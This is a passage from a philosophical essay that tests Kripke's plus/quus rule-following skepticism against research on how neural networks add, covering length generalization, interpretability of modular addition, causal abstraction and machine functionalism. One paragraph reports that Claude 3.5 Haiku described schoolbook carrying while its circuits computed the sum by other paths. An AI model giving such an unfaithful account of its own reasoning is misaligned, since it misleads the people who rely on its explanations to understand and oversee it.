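| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | Plain text | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | Text plus number vectors | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | Plain text | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
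| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | Text plus number vectors | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | Abacus-style position marks | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | Plain text | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | Text plus number vectors | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

In the "digit columns" version, the model receives each number as a list of digits sorted by place and produces its answer through a separate number decoder. In the "number vectors" version, it reads and writes ordinary text, but each number's tokens also carry a vector that encodes the number's value. These models are small and some are several years old, so the table is weak evidence about the strongest current models. Also, *n* is only the longest length in the extra training, and the models may have read longer sums before that.

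Ordinary slips cannot explain Llama-3.2-1B's steep fall in accuracy. If the model made mistakes at a steady rate per digit, 94% accuracy on the shorter sums would imply about 90% on sums of 16 or 17 digits, but it scored 0.1%. Tokenization may be partly responsible. Llama's tokens hold three digits each, so a 15-digit number fills five tokens and a 16-digit number needs a sixth. But models with one digit per token also fail. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) trained one of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits. It got 91.5% of sums right at those lengths, 13.0% at 13 to 20 digits and none at 21 to 30.

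Exact-match scoring makes the fall look sharper than scoring each digit separately would. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports that a transformer which had learned sums of one to eight digits predicted 58.61% of the answer tokens correctly at nine digits when given the correct earlier tokens each time. If its errors were independent, it would get ten tokens in a row right less than 1% of the time. A network can therefore keep part of its skill and still score close to zero on whole sums.

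Barman and colleagues also examined Llama-3.2-1B with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to read information from a network's internal numbers. After plain training, the probe could usually recover the last digit of each addend (87.0% and 98.1% of the time), but it recovered the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. In the version with number vectors, the rate for the sum rose to 84.8%, but the model still got only 0.10% of sums right at 18 or 19 digits. A model can therefore have the last digit of short sums available internally and still fail on long ones. The probe used numbers below 1,000, so it doesn't show what happens inside the network on the sums that it gets wrong.

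### Helping the network line up the digits

A transformer that reads a sum written in a single row has to work out which digits belong in the same column. Researchers can mark each column with a letter. With the lowest digit first, 68 + 57 = 125 becomes "a8b6 + a7b5 = a5b2c1". Ordinary transformers struggle to extend even binary addition to longer numbers without such hints, according to *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026).

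McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, put the same information into the position vectors. Their Abacus embeddings give one vector to the ones digit of every number, another to every tens digit, and so on. They trained small transformers from scratch on 20 million sums with addends of up to 20 digits, written lowest digit first. The best design, which also ran the same layers repeatedly, averaged 99.1% accuracy on longer sums of up to 100 digits. The previous record for addition was about two and a half times the trained length.

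The method works partly because it trains position vectors that short sums would normally leave untrained. In each round of training, position numbering starts at a random number from 1 to 100, so a 20-digit number may occupy positions 100 to 119. This trains the vectors that a 100-digit sum needs, even though the training data contains no sums of that length. As McLeish and colleagues acknowledge, the method cannot work beyond the positions covered in training, although engineers can raise the limit of 100.

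Qwen3-0.6B benefited from similar marks, as the table shows. Barman and colleagues point out that the marks show only which digits line up and nothing about carrying. Even so, accuracy at 23 or 24 digits rises from zero to 34.20%. The researchers attribute the gain to an inductive bias, meaning whatever in a network's design or training makes it extend its examples in one way and not another.

Chance also affects how well networks add numbers longer than those they were trained on. McLeish and colleagues describe an experiment by Yongchao Zhou and others, who trained networks the same way except for the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Some of the networks were almost perfect on 100-digit sums, while others got every 90-digit sum wrong. Networks with much the same history of use therefore had very different dispositions, so a dispositionalist can't determine what a network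 means by "+" from its training data alone.

Training a network to write out its steps can also extend the range. A method proposed by Kaiying Hou and others in 2024 breaks an algorithm into small updates like those of a Turing machine. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) surveys this and other work on formats, position marks and written steps. It reports that transformers have stayed above 95% accuracy on numbers two to seven times the trained length, but that accuracy declines rapidly as the numbers get longer. Barman and colleagues tried written steps on a different task. They trained a small transformer on lists of up to 40 numbers, where it had to output whether all the numbers so far were positive. Writing down the running answer after each number let the network handle longer lists, but its accuracy still collapsed before the lists reached 100 numbers.

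### Supplying the rule in the question

Barman and colleagues tested whether the models fail because nobody has told them the rule. They used larger models with no extra training, and the question stated the column rule for addition, with the last digit of each number removed after each step. The model had to record every step and then give the sum. They used 100 pairs of numbers at each length.

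When given the rule, Qwen3-32B (2025), run with its extended reasoning switched off, fell from 90% at 5 digits to 39% at 35, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (2024) fell from 82% to zero. The rule helped Qwen3-32B, which at 35 digits scored only 26% when asked for the sum alone and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way. But the other models mostly did worse with the rule than with the better of those two prompts.

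The steps Qwen3-32B wrote down evidently did not produce its answers. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps. For 55900 + 40560, it removed the last digits properly but put a 0 in front of its answer at every step, whatever the digits were. Its final line of working implied 100000, but it then gave the correct sum, 96460. Over all the lengths tested, its carries were right about half the time, no better than if it had always recorded the same carry.

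To Kripke's skeptic, explicit instructions are only further signs to interpret. They constrain the model even less in this experiment, because it can repeat part of them and reach its answer another way. Its correct sums are therefore not evidence that it applied the rule in the question. It may also still have some method of adding when the steps it writes are faulty.

### Larger models without a calculator

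In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add random numbers and give only the answer. They used 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits, and all became much less accurate as the numbers grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run short programs, but it sometimes didn't run any or copied their output wrongly.

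Most errors fell into two classes. In a misalignment, the model adds as if one number were shifted by a few places. In a close carry error, it carries from a column that totals 9, or fails to carry from one that totals 10. These two classes account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5's tokens hold up to three digits, and its accuracy was higher when the number of digits was a multiple of three and every token was therefore full.

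Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors occur almost at random. Suppose that a model has the same chance *p* of a mistake at every close carry, independently of the others. It then gets a sum with *k* close carries right with this probability:

(1 − p)^k

About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has around 15 of them. If the model had a 2% chance of making a mistake at each one, it would get 74% of such sums right. The formula fits Google's Gemma 3 27B closely and some of the other models less well.

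These models are from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may be better at long sums. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on 44 combinations of numerical task and number format, so its results cover more than addition. On numbers longer than the benchmark's ordinary range, GPT-5.4's score fell from 76.6% to 40.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 82.2% to 50.0%. Gemini 3's score fell only from 86.4% to 85.0% when it could reason at length before answering, which took about 6,000 extra tokens per question.

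Reasoning helps with addition. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was 76.6% accurate with minimal reasoning and 98.4% accurate with maximal reasoning, though the paper checks only the first 15 significant digits. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check from June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers. Neither result shows how the newest models do on hundred-digit sums.

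### Does a collapse show that the model means quus?

Barman and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yang Yan and others, on whether large language models "truly grasp addition", among many studies in which arithmetic skill does not carry over to longer numbers. They argue that a model that had learned the rule would keep giving correct sums for longer numbers, or at least get worse gradually as memory or precision ran short. Because their models' performance collapses instead, they conclude that the models have learned regularities that hold only near the trained lengths.

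This is well supported as a claim about what the models can do. The plain Llama-3.2-1B does not compute 16-digit sums, and occasional slips don't explain the failure. But the collapse doesn't show which function its "+" stands for. It may stand for addition, in which case the model gets long sums wrong, or for some odd function that matches addition up to 15 digits, in which case the model's answers are correct. Both hypotheses fit every answer in the test.

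Inferring that a network computes quus because its accuracy collapses beyond the trained length assumes plain dispositionalism, the view that a system's dispositions determine which function it computes. Kripke objects that this view can't distinguish a mistake in following one rule from correctly following another, so anyone who relies on his arguments can't also make this inference.

The suddenness of the failure doesn't settle which function the model was computing either. A pocket calculator with room for eight digits will add 99,999,998 and 1, and show an error if the user then adds 2 more. We don't conclude that it had been computing something other than addition. A transformer also has parts that fail abruptly when the input exceeds their fixed capacity, such as position vectors that training never used.

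It would also be strange if a network's wrong answers helped determine what it means by "+". Networks trained the same way but with different random seeds would then mean different functions. Giving Qwen3-0.6B position marks would have changed what it meant by "+" rather than made it better at addition. A determined dispositionalist might accept this. It is more natural to say that the marks reduced its errors, but that description assumes that addition was the target.

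### Would success at every tested length answer the skeptic?

Papazov and colleagues have come much closer to lasting success than the transformer studies. Instead of transformers, they used small neural controllers that read and write one square at a time on a grid that can grow without limit. For decimal addition, they trained the controllers on 250 worked examples with numbers of at most three digits. The best controllers passed every test up to 5,000 digits, the longest the researchers tried. They made no errors in the roughly 50 million steps needed to add two 5,000-digit numbers consisting entirely of nines.

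The researchers also constructed quus-like rivals to the correct adder. One is a binary adder that reproduces every worked example with numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer sums. It is only slightly more complicated than the correct adder, with 14 internal states instead of 11. Even a training set containing every short example could not rule it out. Yet most of the networks large enough to contain this faulty adder learned to add correctly up to the limit of the tests. Something in the training favours the correct adder, but the researchers leave open what it is.

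More tests would not remove the doubt in general. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take the descriptions of any two such devices and return a length such that, if the devices behave alike on all inputs up to that length, they behave alike on all inputs. They did, however, extract small finite-state controllers from their trained networks and prove that these add correctly at every length. The proofs depend on the controllers' tables of states, which no number of correct answers could have replaced.

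Rivadeneira Quintero describes an experiment that shows how easily a real device can pass a test of addition and still compute something other than addition. He had an AI agent write new weights for addition directly into two small Qwen2.5 models, five times for each. All ten versions got 3,000 out of 3,000 random sums right, at lengths of up to 30 digits. But the agent reported that they can fail when five to eight neighbouring columns each total 9. In 444,444,445 + 555,555,555, for example, the carry from the ones column has to travel through eight such columns. Random sums seldom contain such a long run, and a test of 3,000 has only about one chance in four of including even a run of five.

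A test can be too narrow in ways other than length. The Neural GPU, an older network, extended binary addition to 2,000 digits in its best training runs. But according to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), every trained version failed on some highly regular sums with only a few digits.

A tester who knows which sums to try can find all these failures. But even if a transformer got every sum that fits in its context window right, its answers would not rule out the skeptic's quus, which differs from addition only on sums too long for the window.

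Barman and colleagues say that stronger position marks, written steps or tools might extend the range further, and that this would fit their argument because such methods supply structure beyond finite use. But if so, no result of a length test could count against the argument, and the collapse isn't evidence for it either.

One proposal is to test whether models can form general rules by abstraction and apply them repeatedly. In one test, Qwen3-32B had to turn a word problem into a formula, such as (a − b − c)d, and then use the formula with new values. It wrote the correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. With everyday quantities, it calculated 181 of those 191 correctly, but only 90 when the largest quantity had 13 digits. The test usefully separates stating a rule from carrying it out, but it doesn't answer the skeptic, who can still ask what the minus sign in the formula stands for.

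### Whether there is a disposition to idealize from

The dispositionalist's idealization assumes that the speaker already tends to do something that would yield the sum if continued for longer, and the experiments bear on this assumption. Warren, for example, starts from simple dispositions to respond to single columns. It is an open question whether a language model has any such tendency.

The way accuracy declines as sums get longer is some evidence of what a model is disposed to do. If a model makes mistakes at a steady low rate per column, it handles nearly every column correctly, and long sums go wrong only because they have many columns. The dispositionalist can point to this tendency to handle columns correctly and ask what answers it would produce without the mistakes. Gemma 3 27B's carrying errors seem to fit this pattern, but its misalignments need a separate explanation.

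Llama-3.2-1B with plain text gives the dispositionalist nothing comparable. A 16-digit sum takes up a tiny part of its context window, so the model doesn't fail for lack of room. Nor does it fail because of random sampling, since the researchers always took its most probable token. If we lengthened the window and removed every random error, it would still get the sum wrong. The dispositionalist could retrain it on longer numbers or add position marks, but he would then be describing the dispositions of a different model.

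The controllers that Papazov and colleagues trained are at the other extreme. Like the two-state adder, they use the same small set of responses at every length, and longer sums require only more squares and more time. If any network's dispositions to add can be idealized, theirs can. McLeish's transformers are in between, since they can add numbers much longer than those in their examples, but only as far as their trained positions allow.

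A smooth decline in accuracy over a hundred digits does not guarantee that the trend continues to a thousand. Two models could have identical scores up to a hundred digits and differ afterwards, because one repeats a procedure for each column while the other relies on a separate response for each position. To tell them apart, we would have to find out how each network produces its answers.

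## What the network's internal procedure settles

Two networks can give the same answer to every sum by different methods. Perhaps the method determines which function a system computes, rather than the answers. On this view, a system that adds column by column and carries is adding, while one that first checks whether either number is 57 or more is quadding. A finite method can also cover infinitely many sums, as the two-state adder shows.

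### Written steps and working parts

If a speaker states the procedure in words, the skeptic can reinterpret "carry" as he reinterpreted "count". The speaker has never added numbers with more than a billion digits, so by "carry" she may have meant an operation that stops after a billion columns. Barman and colleagues hope that recursion can help models form general rules, because a recursive procedure can apply to numbers of any size. But a recursive definition is also made of words, so the skeptic can reinterpret it as he can the equations that define addition.

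A causal mechanism such as a gear works whether or not anyone understands it, whereas a person has to understand an instruction before acting on it and may understand it in an unintended way. An engineer may misread a printout of a network's weights, but her mistake doesn't change the network's output. So there is no regress in which each rule needs another rule to interpret it.

The skeptic can still object that nothing makes the mechanism an *adding* mechanism until someone matches its parts to the steps of addition. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, examine what such a match requires. Early accounts asked only for a mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's states that preserved the order of steps. Critics argued that such mappings are far too easy to find. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the match to survive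 interventions, so that changing a part of the system has the same effect as the corresponding change to the algorithm:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the system, H is the algorithm, *i* is a change to the system, ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm, and τ translates the system's states into the algorithm's.

Suppose we think a certain group of neurons stores the carry from the ones column. We run the network on 61 + 52, which has no such carry, and record the activity of those neurons. Then we run it on 68 + 57 and replace their activity with the recorded values. If the neurons store the carry, and the network uses it as the algorithm does, the answer should change from 125 to 115.

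Decoding the carry from the neurons with a probe would be weaker evidence. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to working out a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might be able to do it, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

### Addition on a dial with 113 numbers

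Researchers have worked out in detail how some small networks add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. This means subtracting 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 68 + 57 gives 12. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly memorized those but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

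The trained network adds *a* and *b* as follows:

1. It places each number on several dials. On the dial with frequency *k*, going up by one turns the hand through k/113 of a full circle. The number *a* is therefore at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents this position by the cosine and sine of the angle.
2. It combines the two positions to get the cosine and sine of the total angle, using two identities from trigonometry:
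   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 if *c* is the right answer and smaller otherwise.
4. It adds up the results from all the dials, and the answer with the highest total gets the highest probability.

On a dial with k = 1, the numbers 68 and 57 turn the hand through 68/113 and 57/113 of a circle. Together, these turns make one full circle and 12/113 of another, leaving the hand at the position for 12. The network doesn't have to check whether the total has passed 112, because a full circle brings the hand back to its starting point.

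A single dial would leave some answers hard to tell apart. The network uses five, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first dial, 20 is almost in the same place as the right answer, 12, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to just under a full circle. The cosine is 0.998 for 20 and 1 for 12. But if all five dials count equally, 12 scores 5 and 20 scores only about 1.4.

The researchers tested this account by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions clearly worse, while keeping only those frequencies cut the loss, a measure of error, by 70%. Most individual neurons also fit the account, since the researchers could replace 433 of the 512 with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single frequency, without affecting accuracy. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a similar test on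 other small models that add modulo a prime, in which five frequency components were necessary and sufficient to preserve the solution.

### When there are no further cases

Addition modulo 113 is defined for only 12,769 pairs of inputs, and anyone can check all of the sums. No quus-like function can therefore agree with it on all of these pairs and differ elsewhere. The finitude problem doesn't arise for this network, because its finite dispositions can cover the whole function. The dispositionalist can rely on the complete list of answers without appealing to the procedure.

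The error and normativity problems remain, because they arise even for a function with finitely many cases.

It is also unclear what the network's symbols stand for. Kripke takes the numerals for granted and asks only about "+". But this network receives each number as an arbitrary code, and nothing about the code for 68 makes it larger than the code for 57. This matters because different operations can have the same pattern of answers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes transformers that multiply modulo a prime by turning multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. A network that gives the right answer for every pair of numbers from 1 to 6 could therefore count as multiplying modulo 7, or as adding the exponents modulo 6. Its wiring and its answers are the same under both descriptions.

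Suppose an engineer adds a code for the number 113 to Nanda's network. She has to choose its position on the dials, much as she would have to choose new position vectors for a longer context window. The obvious choice is one step after 112, which is where 0 already is. If she continues in the same way, the network will add modulo 113 for any numbers she gives it. So the procedure suggests extending the function as addition modulo 113, not as ordinary addition.

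### How language models add

Large language models also represent numbers partly by their positions on dials. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a 2024 study by Tianyi Zhou and others found that a model's attention layers use fast-turning dials for modular arithmetic, such as whether the answer is odd or even, while its other layers use slower ones to estimate the answer's size. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark later found that language models represent numbers on a helix, and that a model builds the helix for *a* + *b* from those for *a* and *b*. But *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that whether models trained on addition from scratch develop such features depends on how the tokenizer splits up the numbers.

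Yaniv Nikankin and others argued in 2025 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number in a certain range, and raise the probability of answers that fit it. Enough of these heuristics together usually produce the right answer, although none is a rule for addition. Researchers at Anthropic reported something similar in 2025 when they traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the usual schoolbook method of carrying the 1. A dispositionalist who appeals to the network's procedure therefore can't rely on the model's own description of it.

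*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) examines Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B, starting with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than counting around a 12-month cycle as one might expect. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from a months question into an ordinary sum, it often answered 14 and never answered with a month.

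The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there. On sums of numbers from 1 to 100, the model is normally right 95% of the time. When the researchers switched off the 28 neurons, its accuracy fell to 24%, but when they switched off all the other neurons of that kind in the layer, it fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons form clusters, and each cluster works out the sum on a dial that repeats after 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. For 18 + 4, the dial with 10 positions points to 2. The dial with two positions separates odd sums from even ones, and when the researchers switched off its two neurons, the model gave more probability to answers next to the right one.

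All six dials return to their starting positions after 100 steps, so they can't distinguish 14 from 114. The researchers saw signs of this when they copied the internal state from a months question into a sum. The model gave extra probability to 114 as well as 14, and sometimes favored 114. They suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds when it works with months. Other parts of the model must supply the hundreds in ordinary sums, and the researchers think they probably missed some neurons with longer periods. But if we idealized only the 28 neurons they found, we would get addition modulo 100, not plus.

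None of these studies shows that a language model has a part that works like the two-state adder. *Close enough?* cites work by Wen and others that traces many errors in long sums to a carry signal that noise pushes over a boundary, making a digit one too high or too low. This suggests that some models do something like carrying. But the experiments by Feucht and colleagues used numbers up to 100, which fit in a single token of this model, so they don't show how it passes a carry from one token to the next, as longer numbers would require.

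### Many algorithms for one network

An appeal to procedure also requires a fact about which procedure a network uses. Networks trained on the same task can use different ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that small changes to the training settings or starting weights can make a network that adds modulo a number learn a method called "Pizza" instead of the "Clock" method described above. Some networks contain several imperfect copies of a method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind this variety. The variety alone does not support the skeptic, since two people can both mean plus even if one adds in columns and the other uses an abacus.

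A single network that fits several algorithms at once would be more troubling. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests for this in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network computes XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. XOR is also addition modulo 2, like the dial with only two positions. The network might work out "one or the other, but not both", or it might work out "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

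The researchers found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could do the whole task on their own. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates on average, for a total of 45,543. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm required. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In other networks of this type, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but more than one interpretation remained.

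All of these interpretations give the same outputs for the four cases of XOR, so the network computes the same function under each of them. If a function had untested cases, interpretations could differ over which function the network computes, because two algorithms that fit the network equally well so far might give different outputs in those cases.

Matching a network to an algorithm becomes trivial if the mapping between them can be as complicated as we like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such a mapping exists between any network and any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. They also trained complex mappings on language models with random weights, using the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The mappings passed 100% of the intervention tests,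 although the models had learned nothing.

This lets Kripke's skeptic reinterpret mechanisms after all. He can choose an unusual mapping for a group of neurons, just as he chose an unusual meaning for "carry." Sutter and colleagues note that the triviality disappears if we allow only linear mappings, which read information from a fixed set of directions in the network's activity. But nobody has shown that networks store all their information this way, and some evidence suggests that they don't.

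A complex mapping can carry out the algorithm itself, so its success may tell us little about the network. The best defence is to test whether the mapping predicts anything it wasn't fitted to. Feucht and colleagues fitted their dials to ordinary sums and then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to multiply the strength of the dial signals by ten, but the answers moved in the predicted direction. This would be hard to explain if the dials existed only in the researchers' description.

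Rival explanations also arise in larger models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in pretrained language models and found that alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that the evidence for a circuit also depends on defensible choices by the analyst. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if we only want to predict and control a network, but the dispositionalist needs the procedure to settle what the network computes.

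### What inspection can rule out

Some claims about a mechanism can be settled without identifying a unique algorithm. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask when a finite number of experiments can establish such a claim. Their answer depends on a quantity D, the average amount of evidence that each trial gives against the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. If D is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is positive, a sufficiently reliable test is possible, and the expected number of trials is at least:

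ln(1/α) / D

where α is the accepted risk of asserting the claim when it is false. With a risk of 5% and D = 0.1, the minimum is about 30 trials.

D can be zero if we look only at answers. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to say whether the number of 1s in a sequence was odd or even, and all reached 100% accuracy. Yet interventions inside the networks revealed that the smallest group of neurons that carried the answer had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also established 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion weights.

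The same approach can exclude a built-in switch at 57. In Nanda's network, such a switch would need a component that affects the answer and responds differently to numbers below and above 57. But five repeating waves can't reproduce a single jump at 57, and the network works better when everything except those waves is removed from its output. For this network, the result only confirms what the full list of answers already shows. Inspection is more useful when there are too many sums to test. If we could show that a language model handles every column with the same components, we could rule out a switch at a forty-digit number without trying every forty-digit sum.

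Nobody has shown this for a language model, and the bag of heuristics suggests it may be false of some. A neuron that responds only to numbers in a certain range is a small switch. A model built from many such neurons may give the right sum for most familiar numbers without a single procedure it repeats for larger ones. Inspecting it might give us a reason to doubt that its mechanism favours plus, even if its answers so far are correct.

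Inspecting the network can't rule out a quus that differs from addition only on sums too long for the context window. A network that computes this quus within the window needs no additional switch, because there it does exactly what a network computing plus does. The two hypotheses can describe the same network with the same weights, so no intervention can distinguish them, and D is zero in the test that He and colleagues propose.

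The defender of procedures may say that the network has an adding mechanism with a limited reach, but the skeptic can reply that it has a quadding mechanism with the same reach. The small controllers that Papazov and colleagues trained are less open to this reply, because their procedure has a next step for every further column. A transformer that has to fit the whole sum in its window has a procedure with no next step once the window is full.

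## Error and malfunction: what the network should have answered

A mechanism that handles numbers only up to a certain length may be an adder that stops too soon, or a quadder that has done everything it should. We have to know what the mechanism is supposed to do to choose between these descriptions. Wrong answers to short sums raise the same issue, because an answer can be wrong only by some standard. The dispositionalist has to find that standard among facts about what the mechanism does.

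### Mistakes that come out correct

Suppose Kripke's speaker reliably forgets to carry when a column totals 15, so that she is disposed to answer "115" to 68 + 57. Let D(x, y) be the answer she is disposed to give for *x* and *y*. According to plain dispositionalism, she means the function *f* by "+" exactly when this holds for every pair she has a disposition about:

f(x, y) = D(x, y)

Her answer is correct if it equals f(x, y). But because she is disposed to answer "115" for 68 and 57, f(68, 57) is 115, and her answer is correct. So is every other answer she is disposed to give, which means she can make a mistake only by departing from her dispositions. A single pair of numbers is enough to raise this error problem, and it would arise even for a speaker who lived forever and could take in numbers of any size.

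Philosophers call a more general version of this problem the disjunction problem, which Fodor made famous. A state that represents horses may also occur when someone glimpses a cow on a dark night. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents horses-or-cows-on-dark-nights, and the person has made no mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats this as a problem for any theory of representation in animals or neural networks.

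The dispositionalist may reply that the speaker would withdraw "115" if someone went through the addition with her column by column, and that this further disposition should perhaps outweigh the first. But a confident teacher might also talk her out of a correct answer. The dispositionalist therefore needs to explain what makes one correction better than the other without appealing to the correct sum.

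The normativity problem would remain even for a system that makes no errors. Imagine a network like the one Nanda and colleagues trained, which answers all 12,769 sums modulo 113 correctly. Its dispositions fit exactly one function. If somebody then alters a few weights so that the network answers 13 instead of 12 to 68 + 57, its dispositions fit a slightly different function, for which 13 is right. Saying that the network has gone wrong assumes that its old dispositions set a standard for its new ones. Kripke objects that even a complete description of what a system will do leaves out what it should do. We can take this "should" in Boghossian's modest sense, which requires only conditions of correct use.

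### Multiplication and nultiplication

Kripke applied these problems to machines in a footnote to his 1982 book and at greater length in his 1984 lecture. Burgess explains that the functionalists Kripke was criticizing start from the fact that different machines can run the same program. For example, a mechanical adder carries a one by turning a gear, and an electronic adder by sending a pulse. If mental processes are like steps in a program, the functionalist can describe them without saying what the brain is made of.

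However, every physical machine realizes its program imperfectly. It sometimes produces a wrong output, and eventually it breaks down for good. A machine that we built to multiply will therefore not give the product of every pair of numbers, and its outputs will fit other functions as well. In Burgess's exposition, the rival is "nultiplication":

x nultiplied by y = x × y, if x and y are both less than N

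x nultiplied by y = 0, otherwise

He suggests that N be a power of ten safely above the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. That is too small for his purpose, because physicists estimate that there are very roughly 10^80 particles, and encryption software routinely multiplies numbers with hundreds of digits. But the example works if N has more digits than any machine will ever be able to store.

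The functionalist can say that the machine multiplies because it would give the product if it didn't malfunction. Kripke's answer is, in Burgess's view, the most crucial point of the whole discussion. "Malfunctioning" does not name a physical property, because a machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physics does not deal with what things are supposed to do. The physical facts support only a statement about a machine and a program together:

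machine x is malfunctioning, considered as a realization of program y

Suppose a machine prints 0 for two numbers larger than N. It is malfunctioning as a multiplier but working perfectly as a nultiplier. If it prints the product instead, the verdicts are reversed. Both verdicts may be statements of physical fact, but we can't tell from them which program the machine realizes. In *Kripke contra computationalism*, Feser (2012) concludes more generally that no physical features of a computer determine whether it adds or quadds, however many outputs we observe.

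Jeff Buechner has defended and extended this argument. In *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, he describes a circle in which we have to idealize a machine's behaviour to know which function it computes, but have to know which function it computes to idealize its behaviour. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) denies that the argument is only a weak skepticism, which would leave open sources of evidence that could settle the matter. At each step of a computation, the same event can be normal operation for one function and a breakdown for another. Opening the machine to inspect the event more closely doesn't help if the question is how to classify it.

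Kripke thought the argument also works against versions of functionalism that define mental states by their causes and effects and don't mention programs. Burgess says he cannot see how. The argument about programs is the one that matters for a transformer, since people commonly describe a trained network as having learned an algorithm.

### What causal conditions can exclude

Edward Stabler replied to Kripke in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987). He argued that the usual definition of physical computation avoids the charge of circularity if we elaborate it slightly.

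An engineer can describe good working conditions without naming a function. She can require that the temperature stay between two limits, that the supply voltage be steady and that no gear have lost a tooth, and then ask what the machine does under those conditions. Her list doesn't mention addition, so her account isn't circular in its wording. But Kripke can ask why she chose this list. Another engineer might add the condition that the machine has processed at most a million columns, or count a missing tooth as part of the design. The first engineer has a good answer if her conditions apply to each gear separately and are the same for every gear of that type. A condition on the number of columns would then look out of place. Her answer, though, relies on a preference for uniform conditions as well as on the physics of the machine.

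*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) gives a more detailed account of what it takes for a physical system to implement an abstract machine. It responds to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state machine that takes no input. Putnam considered an arbitrary object, say a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, so we can divide the seven minutes into seven stages, label the odd ones A and the even ones B, and say that the rock has run a program that alternates between A and B.

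Chalmers objects that this labels only what actually occurred. On his account, for every entry in the machine's table, being in the corresponding physical state and receiving the corresponding input would have to cause the system to enter the right next state and give the right output. A device therefore realizes the two-state adder only if it would respond correctly to all 200 combinations of digits and carry, including any that nobody ever enters.

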